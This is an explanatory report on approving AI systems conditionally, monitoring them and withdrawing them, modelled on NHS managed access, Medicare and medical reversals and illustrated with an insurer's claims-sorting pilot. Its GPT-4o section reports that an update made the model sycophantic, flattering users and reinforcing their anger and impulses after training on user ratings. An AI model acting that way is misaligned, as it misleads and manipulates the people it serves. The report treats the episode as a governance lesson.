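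The NHS relaunched the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2016 as a managed access scheme. NICE now appraises every new cancer drug, and a drug enters the fund only with a plan for collecting evidence and a date for a second appraisal. A similar fund covers medicines for other diseases.

Most drugs pass that second appraisal. Kang and Cairns (2022), in *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right*, studied the first 24 drugs to leave the reformed fund and found that NICE recommended 21 (87.5%) for routine use. Eighteen of the recommendations were the same as before and three had minor changes. Of the three drugs that failed, one failed because the company chose not to make a case for it.

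The second decision should normally have come within two years of the first, but on average it took almost three. Afsardeir's *Bridging the Uncertainty* covers 24 second appraisals between February 2022 and March 2025. NICE recommended 23 of the drugs, five of them for a narrower group of patients, and the median time from entry to routine funding was 43.6 months. The two sets of drugs overlap in 2022, so their totals can't simply be added together.

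Drugs were approved much more often than the doubts about them were resolved. Kang and Cairns found that the fund had limited success in reducing the doubts that had kept the drugs out of routine use. They counted a doubt as resolved if the second appraisal didn't mention it, which would, if anything, overstate the fund's success. Afsardeir, who works for a consultancy, reports that every second appraisal at least partly addressed the original doubts, but only five of the 24 left no substantial uncertainty.

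NICE's own staff have begun a fuller evaluation. *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, presented by Okediji, Austin and colleagues at a conference in November 2026, reported early results for 12 randomly chosen topics. The agreements for these topics named 30 uncertainties, of which the second appraisal resolved 37%, partly resolved 17% and left 47% unresolved. In four topics, the drug's relative benefit also looked slightly smaller with the later data. The sample is small, and the percentages count minor and crucial uncertainties equally. NICE is using the work in an internal review of managed access.

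One reason questions went unanswered is that the agreements didn't always cover them. Trigg, Barnish and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Uncertainties and Data Collection Agreements*, compared 39 agreements with the 108 key uncertainties the committees had identified. Only 17 covered all the committee's uncertainties. Common omissions were how long patients would stay on treatment and whether trial results would apply to NHS patients. Yet 30 of the 39 agreements included topics the committee had not raised.

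Limited time was another obstacle. The most common doubt was how long patients would live, and a few years of extra data can only partly resolve that for a drug that may extend life by many years. The most useful new evidence usually came from longer follow-up of patients in trials that were already running.

### NHS data that committees rarely used

The reformed fund was also supposed to show how drugs worked in ordinary NHS care. Hospitals record cancer drug treatment in a national dataset, from which analysts can calculate how long patients live and how long they stay on a drug. The NICE report *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) found that these data rarely changed the economic model at the second appraisal, even when using them was feasible.

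NICE's technical advisers therefore reran the models for past appraisals with the NHS data. Patients often died sooner than those in the trials and often spent less time on the drug. These differences can partly offset each other in the cost per QALY, because shorter treatment costs less. The cost per QALY changed by less than 5% in four appraisals and rose by at least 20% in five, including one in which it roughly tripled. The advisers judged that the new figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of the 11 appraisals they reviewed.

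That share is probably too high for the fund as a whole, because the advisers mostly chose drugs whose NHS results seemed to differ from the trial results. The NHS data covered only patients who took the new drug, so to estimate what would have happened without it, the advisers had to assume that its relative benefit was the same as in the trial. Claire and colleagues recommend that companies routinely include such an analysis or explain why they haven't.

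### Why drugs win approval with questions still open

A high approval rate alongside so many unanswered questions could mean that the scheme works well or that it barely tests anything.

*Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* examined 29 appraisals from 2014 to 2016 and found that funding depended on the expected cost per quality-adjusted life year, not on how uncertain the evidence was. The charitable explanation is that a committee can make a good decision without answering every question.

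A lower price can remove the need for more evidence. Suppose a drug costs an extra £10,000 per patient and adds between 0.3 and 0.5 QALYs. Its cost per QALY is then between £20,000 and £33,000, and a committee might reasonably want more data. If the company reduces the extra cost to £7,000, the range becomes £14,000 to £23,000. The drug's benefit is just as uncertain as before, but the drug is now good value even on the pessimistic estimate. Trigg and colleagues note that companies may offer a larger discount to make up for remaining uncertainty.

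The entry tests also select promising drugs, so most should succeed. Afsardeir found that companies claimed similar health gains at the first and second appraisals, which suggests that the early predictions were about right.

A critic would answer that the companies supplied both sets of predictions. By the second appraisal, doctors have prescribed the drug for three years or more, and a refusal would deny it to future patients. Committees may demand less of a familiar treatment, as the Quebec hospital assessors seem to have done. If so, the evidence has little effect on the decision, and the temporary approval is effectively final.

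The approval rate doesn't show which view is right, since a good entry test and a lenient exit test would both produce it. Secret discounts make it even harder for outsiders to judge whether the price was low enough to make up for the remaining doubts. The charitable explanation probably accounts for many of the approvals, but it assumes that committees knew the open questions didn't matter. NICE's finding about unused NHS data counts against that assumption, because in some appraisals the committee apparently had relevant evidence but no analysis of what it meant for value.

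Before a pilot starts, an organisation's board can write down which results would lead it to refuse the deployment. This takes fairly little effort. If no member can name such a result, the pilot will only delay approval.

### Medicare's coverage with evidence development

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people, has a similar scheme called coverage with evidence development. It pays for a promising treatment on condition that patients are enrolled in a trial or registry that collects data. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 27 decisions of this kind from 2005 to 2022.

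Medicare had dropped the data requirement for only four of the treatments, after four to 12 years, and kept paying for them. It had ended national coverage for another two, after 10 and 13 years, and left coverage decisions to regional contractors. The other 21 requirements were still in force, although some were recent.

A lack of published results doesn't explain the delays, since 20 of the 23 treatments with a trial or registry had at least some public results. But Medicare sets no date for reconsidering a decision and doesn't define success in advance. Zeitler and colleagues point out that companies may hesitate to pay for a study when they can't tell how long it will last or what result would satisfy Medicare. Several of the researchers had financial links to device makers, which would like the requirements to end sooner. The researchers propose a timetable with stated criteria, which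 would also make it easier to end coverage of a treatment that doesn't work.

This kind of approval can stall if nobody collects the evidence. In 2011, Medicare agreed to cover home oxygen for cluster headaches, which cause attacks of severe pain, but only for patients in an approved study. Nobody set one up, partly because no company expected to make much money from oxygen, so patients in effect had no coverage. Medicare dropped the study requirement ten years later.

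The registry for implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, had the opposite history. A few manufacturers stood to gain a large new market, heart specialists wanted the answers, and the registry collected data for more than 12 years. But staff had to enter the data separately from their normal work, which gave hospitals a strong reason to leave the registry once Medicare stopped requiring the data in 2018.

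When evidence was missing, England's old fund kept paying for a drug, whereas patients in the United States could not get the oxygen. Both outcomes lasted for years because neither scheme had a deadline for a decision.

### The terms of a workable condition

Each of these failures suggests a term a board should write into a conditional approval. The table's last column applies these terms to the insurer's pilot.

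| Term | What happened without it | The insurer's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| A named question | Fewer than half of the Cancer Drugs Fund agreements covered all of the committee's doubts | Does the system put more than 8% of urgent claims in the wrong queue? Does it save money? Do customers who write poor English wait longer? |
| A measure | Committees had NHS data but no agreed way to use them | Errors on 800 stored urgent claims, and staff hours and mistaken payments for randomly chosen pilot claims compared with the rest |
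| An owner | Nobody set up a study of home oxygen | The claims operations manager supplies the data, and an analyst from internal audit reports the results |
| Funding | Hospitals carried the work of the defibrillator registry and had reason to leave | The claims department sets aside £0.1 million, which includes the analyst's time |
| An end date | Medicare's programmes ran for up to 16 years | The pilot runs from 1 August to 31 January, and the board decides by 28 February |
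| A default | The old fund paid whether or not data arrived | Without a new approval by 28 February, staff switch the system off and team leaders sort every claim |

Choosing the measure takes the most thought. The pilot's 40 or so urgent claims are too few to check the 8% limit, so the analyst can run the system on last year's 800 urgent claims instead. If it puts no more than 48 of them (6%) in the wrong queue, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is just below 8%.

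This pass mark is strict. A system as good as the team leaders, with a true error rate of 8%, would pass only about one time in 50. The board could instead allow 64 errors, which is 8% of the claims, but then a system with a true error rate of 9% would pass nearly one time in five. Either choice is defensible if the board makes it before anyone sees the results.

The board's main precaution, having team leaders check every pilot claim on the day it arrives, also limits the evidence. They correct misplaced urgent claims before customers have to wait, so the pilot can measure the number of mistakes but not the delays they would cause. Checking also takes two hours a day, and the analyst should report the savings with and without that time. If the department later wants to stop checking, it will be asking to use the system in a way the pilot didn't test.

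The question about customers who write poor English may stay partly open. Suppose they filed 60 of the stored urgent claims and the system misplaced five of them. The observed error rate would be about 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 18%. The analyst could add claims from earlier years to narrow the range. If there aren't enough, the board should say so now and decide what to do if the answer is unclear, such as sending those customers' claims to a team leader.

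### Making the deadline hold

The claims department may object that a strict default could end a good project because the analyst fell ill in January. A review after three months reduces this risk. Like NICE's interim review, it would check whether the data are complete and whether anything needs correcting while there is still time. If the pilot fails for an unforeseeable reason, such as a storm that leads to many unusual claims, the department can submit a new proposal with a new plan.

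The deadline protects the department as well as its customers, because a pilot that continues without a decision loses money whether or not the system works. On the figures used earlier, a failing system that handles a tenth of the claims loses the insurer about £12,500 a month. If the system works, the insurer misses about £150,000 in savings from full use for every month without a decision.

The supplier should also have a reason to finish on time. The insurer could negotiate a reduced fee for the pilot, like NICE's temporary price, and pay the full fee only after the board approves wider use. The contract should end with the pilot, because a board that has already paid for three years will find it hard to let the default take effect. The contract should also require the supplier to keep version 3.2 running until the pilot ends, or to warn the insurer of any change.

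Conditional approvals also take staff time. *An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience* lists the administrative work and expense for the health system among the continuing concerns about managed access. A company review board that approves ten six-month pilots a year will have about five running at once. If each takes an analyst one day a week, the board needs a full-time analyst just to learn the results. Without one, it should approve fewer pilots and give a plain yes or no to proposals where more evidence is unlikely to change its decision.

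## Monitoring approved systems and withdrawing them

Suppose the home insurer's pilot succeeds and the board lets the claims department use the system for every claim. The pilot had an end date, but full approval lasts until somebody decides to stop the system. As the earlier calculation showed, much depends on somebody doing so. Hospitals, an AI company and two school districts have all had to stop using a system, and some found it much harder than others.

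### Why stopping is harder than refusing

Withdrawing a system is harder than refusing a proposal because staff have already organised their day around it and would have to change how they work. The manager who asked for it may also not want to admit in front of colleagues that the money spent on licences and training was wasted.

A new proposal has a sponsor who wants an answer, but often nobody is responsible for checking whether an existing system is still worth keeping. Evidence of failure can also take years to appear. Epic's sepsis model, for example, was already in wide use by the time of the Michigan study.

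### Medical reversals

Medicine has a long record of approving practices that later turn out not to work. A medical reversal happens when a good study finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser alternative, such as doing nothing.

*A decade of reversal* (2013) covers every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested an established one. Of those, 146 reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

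*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which can't be reversed because doctors haven't adopted them yet. Excluding those trials raises the share to 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals, gives a rate of 4%, but this is also a share of all randomised trials and needs the same correction.

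| Review | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three leading journals, 2003–2017 (one of them from 2011) | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The reviews used different methods and journals. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted only randomised trials and dropped 19 reversals that a later review had refuted. Even so, later reviews had confirmed only 53% of their 396 reversals. The rest had an inconclusive review or none.

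Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and leading journals probably prefer surprising results, so these figures don't mean that a quarter or more of medicine is useless.

Many of the reversed practices had seemed sensible. In one trial, people on a weight-loss programme who wore an activity tracker lost 3.5 kg in two years, while those who recorded their own progress on a website lost 5.9 kg. In another, stroke patients who wore long compression stockings had almost as many blood clots as those who didn't (10% against 10.5%) and more adverse events (5% against 1%). National guidelines had recommended the stockings. A review board should likewise expect that some AI systems it approved for good reasons would fail a better test.

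### How quickly doctors stop

Publishing a reversal doesn't necessarily change what doctors do, as four well-known US cases show.

| Practice | What the trial found | What happened to its use |
|---|---|---|
| Strict blood sugar control in intensive care | Higher mortality | No change |
| Stents for stable chest pain caused by narrowed arteries | No better than good drug treatment | Fell 13% in a month, but recovered by 2010 |
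| Reopening a fully blocked artery more than a day after a heart attack | No benefit | No decline |
| Combined hormone therapy after the menopause | Heart disease and other risks | Prescriptions for the main product fell 66% within a year |

In *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015) tracked the use of strict blood sugar control in the records of 353,464 patients in 113 US intensive care units. At first, 17% of patients had strictly controlled blood sugar. That share grew slowly and steadily after a 2001 trial suggested that strict control saved lives. It did not fall after a larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, showed that strict control increased deaths.

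Dangerously low blood sugar became 22% less common immediately after the second trial, so staff may have become more careful while continuing the practice. The researchers judged each patient by the most extreme reading on the first day, which is only a rough sign of what staff were trying to do.

Doctors who believe in a practice may also fight evidence against it. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* lists methods such as favourable editorials, selective subgroup analyses and new studies with weak comparators. Official guidelines don't always reduce a practice's use. US heart associations advised against late reopening of blocked arteries in 2007, but the medical journal NEJM reports that registry data on 28,780 patients showed no decline in the procedure.

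Hormone therapy is the encouraging exception. According to *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004), US pharmacies were filling about 90 million prescriptions for it a year when the trial results came out in July 2002. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined product, were 66% lower than a year earlier. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen, fell by 33%, although the trial results were for the combination.

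The prescription data don't show why this case went so differently. One likely reason is that a woman can stop taking a pill, while an intensive care unit has to rewrite its protocol and retrain its nurses. An AI system that sorts every claim is more like the protocol, because a claims handler can't stop using it on their own.

### NICE's grounds for withdrawing guidance

NICE checks its published guidance and can leave it alone, amend it, update it or withdraw it. If new evidence or costs would probably change a recommendation, a committee updates the guidance. A treatment that has become poor value therefore gets a new assessment, while withdrawal is mostly for guidance that is unsafe or out of date. Most of the grounds have a reasonable equivalent for AI:

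| NICE's ground for withdrawal | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| The technology is no longer safe, or its safety has become uncertain | A serious incident, or errors that nobody can explain |
| It has left the market or lost regulatory approval for the use | The supplier ends support, or a new law forbids the use |
| The recommendation no longer fits accepted practice | Staff now do the job in a different way |
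| The technology or the care around it has changed too much for an update | The supplier has replaced the model that the board assessed |
| New guidance replaces the old | The board approves a better system |
| A company has broken its data commitments and corrective action won't help | The department stops reporting the results it promised |

The first ground requires only doubt about safety, not proof of harm. This is a good rule for a board to copy, because proof may come only after many people have been hurt. However, anyone who dislikes a system can claim to doubt its safety, so the board should decide beforehand what counts as a serious doubt.

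NICE can withdraw guidance at any time if it considers the technology unsafe or if the technology has lost its approval. In less urgent cases it reviews the guidance first, and it holds a 28-day consultation only if the right decision is very unclear. It publishes its reason for each withdrawal.

NICE does not automatically reassess a product when a newer version comes out. If the guidance is still valid, NICE may publish a supplement with the new version's technical details, regulatory status and cost, but it does not judge whether the new version works as well as the old one. An organisation with its own test cases can easily do more by running the new version on them before deploying it.

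### Monash Health's SHARE programme

Monash Health, a network of hospitals and other services in Melbourne, Australia, already had a successful process for reviewing new technologies. In 2009 it set up the SHARE programme to find old ones it could remove or restrict, a practice researchers call disinvestment. The state government agreed to fund the programme for three years, and senior executives supported it.

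Harris, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Sustainability in Health care by Allocating Resources Effectively (SHARE) 11*, report what happened to the 19 proposals it considered:

| Outcome | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Set aside or left half-investigated because later ideas looked better | 6 |
| Rejected | 9 |
| Accepted as pilots, then withdrawn during planning | 3 |
| Accepted as a pilot and put into practice | 1 |

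The team had compiled a catalogue of practices with strong evidence against them, but nobody used it to choose projects. Steering committee members instead suggested their own ideas at meetings, and the committee chose among them without explicit criteria, partly by looking for quick wins.

The team also lacked control over the processes it wanted to change. It added a prompt to the instructions for writing hospital guidelines, asking staff to consider whether they could stop doing something. The department in charge of the guidelines removed the prompt because it thought the process was too onerous. The team could not supply managers with local data as planned because it lacked staff and the data were hard to obtain. The programme lost some of its funding in the final year, so the team could not fully evaluate even the one project that went ahead.

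SHARE worked better once someone had to respond to the evidence it sent out. At first it emailed new research to subscribers every week, but nobody had to act on it. The team then limited the service to evidence that a practice was harmful, ineffective or more expensive than an equally good alternative. It compared this evidence with the hospitals' own policies and reported any conflict to the manager with authority over the practice. If the evidence showed harm, the manager had to reply within a month, and the chief executive saw the reply a month later. This brought local practice into line with the evidence, but the process took so much work that the team had to suspend the service. Monash later restarted it with a narrower focus.

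Harris and colleagues note that hospitals often succeed in removing old practices when the aim is to improve safety or introduce something better. Staff resist more when the stated aim is to "disinvest", a word they associate with loss. The researchers studied a single organisation and evaluated a programme they ran themselves, though an external evaluator advised them. Their experience still suggests that an AI board should ask about withdrawal at each system's regular review and require a named manager to answer, rather than run a separate campaign to find systems to cut.

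### AI tools at University of Wisconsin Health

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes the AI committee at University of Wisconsin Health. By 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one refusal to deploy, across nine applications. Deployments outnumbered applications, probably because an improved version of a tool counted as a new deployment.

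Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for a tool that worked properly but was no longer needed. One such tool predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its normal staffing and no longer needed the prediction. The researchers treat removing a tool for errors or poor performance as a separate category, and they list no examples of it. The refusal fits neither category, because the committee rejected that tool for poor performance before anyone used it in care.

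The lack of removals for poor performance could mean that the committee tested tools thoroughly before approving them, that monitoring missed a problem, or that the researchers, who work in Wisconsin, concentrated on successes. Nine applications are too few to tell. Even if each had a 10% chance of failing after launch, there would be a 39% chance that none would fail. The committee at UC Davis did shut down a working model over doubts about its fairness.

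A board should count retirements and removals separately. Otherwise it could report many withdrawals without ever having stopped a system that its users wanted to keep.

Wisconsin's committee sets up a small group for each application. The group continues to meet after launch and checks the model's accuracy and its effect on care. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI inside larger products that suppliers don't advertise as AI.

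### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | Released the update |
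| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its scores on standard tests were good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery.

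The users' approval was weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreeable answers, so the ratings probably helped cause the problem. A trial that measured what users liked was therefore unlikely to reveal it. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it judged its claims system by how much the handlers liked it, since they may like a system that sends difficult claims to someone else.

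OpenAI does not mention setting a stopping rule in advance. It could still act quickly because staff were watching from the first day and the previous version was ready to use. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. The failure was also unusually easy to see, because anyone could read a flattering answer and complain about it. A slight rise in deaths or wrongly delayed claims is much harder to notice.

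### School restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of AI. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York City banned AI use for one school year for students up to eighth grade, when they are about 14. High school students may use a limited set of approved tools. According to the Education Week article *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026), the ban affects nearly 600,000 students. Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year.

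Public opposition seems to have had more influence than test results. In March, New York had proposed leaving most decisions about student use to individual teachers. After a strong backlash, the schools chancellor admitted that the draft "missed the mark". Parents in Los Angeles had also campaigned for limits, but the decision still surprised them and the school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The Los Angeles district had also launched its own AI platform, Ed, in 2024, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

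None of these reports mentions a stopping rule that either district had set in advance. Both restrictions have an end date, but the reports give no conditions for lifting them. A New York coalition that welcomed the ban complained that the policy had no metrics for evaluating AI tools.

The same districts had blocked ChatGPT on their networks in the winter of 2022–23. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Without agreed measures, the districts could easily change their minds again in 2027 without learning whether AI helps students.

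A district doesn't need proof of harm to pause a tool that hundreds of thousands of children use, particularly if there is little evidence that the tool helps. But a pause also takes the tool away from students who were learning well with it, so the district should use the year to find out more. New York plans AI pilots in some schools. The coalition objects to them, but they could provide useful evidence if the district first decides what to measure.

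The restrictions may also be hard to enforce. Klein (2026) warns in another Education Week article, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that turning off generative AI across a whole district may be impossible. Los Angeles relies on software that blocks generative AI on students' laptops and tablets. Google plans to give schools an on/off switch for AI, according to *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026). Before approving any AI feature, a review board should ask the supplier to show how to turn it off without losing the rest of the product.

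### How long a rare harm can go unseen

A small organisation may wait a long time for the first sign of a rare problem. Suppose one claim in 10,000 mentions a danger, such as a smell of gas, and the insurer's system wrongly puts it in the standard queue.

| | Pilot on 10% of claims | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected cases a year | 0.4 | 4 |
| Time needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | 7.5 years | 9 months |

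The six-month pilot covers only 2,000 claims, so there is an 82% chance that it includes no such case. The board might then wrongly conclude that the problem doesn't exist. When nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For 2,000 claims that is 0.15%, or up to 60 dangerous mistakes a year in full use.

These times also depend on staff recognising every case. If they recognise only half, the wait doubles to 15 years in the pilot and 18 months in full use.

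Even then, the insurer wouldn't know whether the system was worse than people. If team leaders make this mistake twice a year and the system makes it four times, the insurer would need about five years of full use to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It shouldn't wait that long. Before launch, it can write a few hundred test claims that mention gas, exposed wiring or a collapsing ceiling and run them through the system. It can also require the supplier to report serious mistakes at other insurers, since ten companies of the same size would together see ten years' worth of one company's cases in a single year.

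### A monitoring plan for the claims system

The insurer's board could make the following plan a condition of full approval:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of urgent claims in the wrong queue. Handlers mark every claim that should have been in the other queue. An analyst also checks standard claims where the customer called to ask about a delay. |
| Other measures | Waiting times for customers who write poor English compared with other customers, and savings after all staff time |
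| Level for an investigation | More than 8% of the quarter's urgent claims are in the wrong queue |
| Level for an immediate stop | 15% or more are in the wrong queue, or a wrongly sorted claim leads to an injury |
| Review dates | Every quarter, with a full review each February and a test of any new version before it goes live |
| People who can switch it off | The claims operations manager or the duty risk officer, without asking anyone else |
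| Fallback | Team leaders sort the claims by hand. They practise on one randomly chosen day each month. |
| Conditions for return | The supplier has explained and fixed the fault, the system has passed a test on urgent claims the supplier has never seen, and the board has approved a restart on 10% of claims |

The level for an investigation needs some arithmetic, because bad luck can look like a fault. The insurer gets about 200 urgent claims a quarter. A system with a true error rate of 6% would misplace 12 of them on average, but more in some quarters. The next table compares two possible levels:

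| Errors that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm each quarter, if the true rate is still 6% | Chance of an alarm each quarter, if the rate has doubled to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or more (above 8%) | 9% | 95% |
| 20 or more (10% and above) | 2% | 84% |

The lower level would cause a false alarm about once every two and a half years, so the insurer can reasonably choose it if an investigation takes only a day or two. An immediate stop disrupts far more work, so it needs a higher level, such as 15%. A system with a true error rate of 8% would reach that level in fewer than 1 in 1,000 quarters.

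Adding more measures would not necessarily make the plan safer. If the board watched ten unrelated measures, each with a 9% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, there would be at least one false alarm in about six quarters out of ten, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Either the operations manager or the risk officer can stop the system alone, but only the board can restart it. The risk officer has this power because the operations manager may hesitate to switch off a system that saves the department money. A mistaken stop would require the insurer to sort by hand for a few days, which is usually less harmful than leaving a dangerous fault in place while managers argue about it.

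The fallback works only if team leaders can still do the job. On the practice days, the insurer can time them and count their mistakes. The count also shows whether people still put 8% of urgent claims in the wrong queue, the figure the board based its limit on. If the team leaders have become slower or less accurate, the insurer should arrange more practice before it relies on them in an emergency.

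## Where AI systems differ from drugs and devices

Health care's review methods mostly assume that a product stays the same and has already passed a regulator. Often neither is true of an AI system, although AI systems are easier to test than medicines. The insurer's monitoring plan requires a test of every new version before it goes live. A hospital pharmacist doesn't need that rule, because a tablet approved by a committee in March will be the same in November.

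### Products that change after approval

NICE describes a new software version once it exists, while the FDA lets the maker agree on changes in advance.

NICE's supplements for new versions contain technical details and prices but no assessment of performance. According to a consultation draft of NICE's manual, an external assessment group normally writes the supplements from public information, and the company checks the facts.

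NICE can also amend its guidance without a new evaluation if a product's version or functions have changed but the original evidence still applies. In May 2024 NICE added the software Viz to an existing recommendation because Viz had obtained a high enough class of CE mark, which shows that a device meets European safety law.

The FDA's method is the predetermined change control plan, which it explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the maker of an AI medical device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new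 application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A review board should follow the FDA's approach to new versions. NICE can leave a new version's safety to the medical device regulator, but no regulator tests the insurer's claims software. A supplement would give the board a price and a list of features, but it wouldn't show whether version 3.3 still recognises a burst pipe.

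The insurer's own plan could let the supplier retrain the system on recent claims and photographs. The claims operations manager could release each retrained version if it put no more than 48 of 800 urgent claims in the wrong queue, the pass mark from the pilot.

Frequent updates raise the chance that some version will meet that pass mark by luck. A version with a true error rate of 8% has about a one in 50 chance of passing. But if the supplier sends 12 such versions in a year and the insurer tests each on a fresh set of claims, the chance that at least one will pass is more than one in five. The analyst should therefore repeat the test on different claims when a version passes after earlier ones have failed.

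A change plan also works only for changes whose effects the supplier can roughly predict. Retraining on newer photographs may qualify, but replacing the product's underlying language model does not, because the new model may make entirely different mistakes.

If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the insurer may not know that the model has changed. The insurer can check for changes with little effort by running the same 100 test claims every Monday. Some models' answers vary slightly from one run to the next, so the analyst first needs to measure the normal variation. If the answers change by more than that and the version number hasn't changed, someone should call the supplier.

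### Triggers for a fresh review

A full review of every update would overwhelm the board, so it needs to decide in advance which changes matter. The insurer could use these triggers:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A repair or new screen layout that leaves the answers to the test claims unchanged | Record it |
| Retraining that the change plan covers | Repeat the stored tests. The operations manager may release a version that passes. |
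| A new underlying model, or a change the supplier won't explain | Repeat the stored tests, run the new version silently beside the old one for two weeks, and have a board member review the results |
| A new purpose or a new group of customers | Fresh review with its own scope |
| New powers, such as writing to customers or changing records | Fresh review |
| Less human checking than the board assumed | Fresh review |

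The last three changes can happen without any change to the software, so a board that tracks only version numbers would miss them. For example, if the claims department stops checking the system's output to save two hours a day, the risk to customers may rise more than it would with a new version.

### One model with many uses

Medicines, like AI systems, can have several uses, and NICE judges only those defined in the scope of the evaluation. Under its manual, NICE applies the same rule to devices and software, because a technology may serve different populations or be used at different points in a patient's care (NICE, 2025). NICE chooses the uses most likely to benefit patients and the health service.

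This practice still works well for AI. Hussein and colleagues give an example of why accuracy in one use may not carry over to another. In a public collection of medical images, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. A model trained on these images may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well on treated patients but miss the untreated ones, who most need the diagnosis.

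General-purpose models make the practice harder to apply because people can invent new uses for them with almost no effort. A drug company needs trials to support a new use of a medicine, but an employee who has permission to summarise meetings with a chatbot only has to type another sentence to have it rank job applicants.

When several uses share one AI system, the board can save time by reviewing the shared parts once. For example, if checking a chatbot's security and contract took ten hours and checking each use took two, reviewing 40 uses this way would take 90 hours, compared with 480 if the board reviewed each from scratch.

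Cuneo and colleagues propose that each test record include the claim it supports, the people and workload it covers, and the version tested. An earlier result counts for a new use only if those conditions still hold. The chatbot's security check probably carries over from meeting notes to job applications, but its accuracy test does not.

### Too many proposals for a full appraisal

Few organisations could appraise every AI use the way NICE appraises a drug, because there are too many. NICE appraises around 70 medicines a year. In June 2026 it listed 894 technology appraisals and 772 pieces of guidance on devices, software and procedures, produced over 27 years. US federal agencies reported more than twice that combined total in AI uses for 2025 alone, although an inventory entry takes far less work than an appraisal.

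NICE's timetable for devices and software would also be too slow. Scoping typically takes about 10 weeks and assessment another 12 to 30, so a committee may first discuss a product five to nine months after work begins.

Backlogs grow quickly when a board has a fixed number of hours. A committee that meets as often as Michigan Medicine's can consider 36 proposals a year if each takes half an hour. If it receives 100 a year, 128 will be waiting after two years, and a new proposal will then wait about three and a half years, longer than most sponsors would wait.

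The board therefore cannot fully appraise every proposal and needs standing permissions for common, low-risk uses. One such permission might let staff draft internal documents with the approved chatbot if they enter no customer data and read the result before sending it. If standing permissions covered 70 of the 100 proposals, the committee could appraise the other 30 within the year.

They may also reduce unapproved use, because employees have less reason to hide a tool when the permitted one is easy to get. If expense records show that many staff use a different chatbot, the board should find out what the approved one lacks before disciplining anyone.

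When several products serve the same purpose, NICE usually assesses them together in one piece of guidance, an approach that suits a large caseload. A company with requests for three meeting transcription tools could likewise write one scope and compare them in one session.

### Evidence that ages quickly

Independent evidence about AI products is scarce. Most US hospitals use predictive models, but Hussein and colleagues report that only about two-thirds test them for accuracy and half for bias. Only six of the 29 publications they reviewed covered how to evaluate outside products.

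Whatever evidence exists about an AI system soon applies to an old version. NICE normally gives companies three years to collect evidence on a device or software product it has approved for early use, but the safety testing company Gray Swan dated its reports on five new models from OpenAI and Google between 10 and 18 November 2026. NICE requires companies to report significant changes to the technology that affect evidence collection, and a board should put the same duty in its contracts.

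Some kinds of evidence go out of date faster than others. LungIMPACT's finding that faster X-ray reports didn't bring faster diagnoses will hold for a newer version of the software as long as patients still have to wait for scans, but a measurement of the software's sensitivity may be out of date after the next update.

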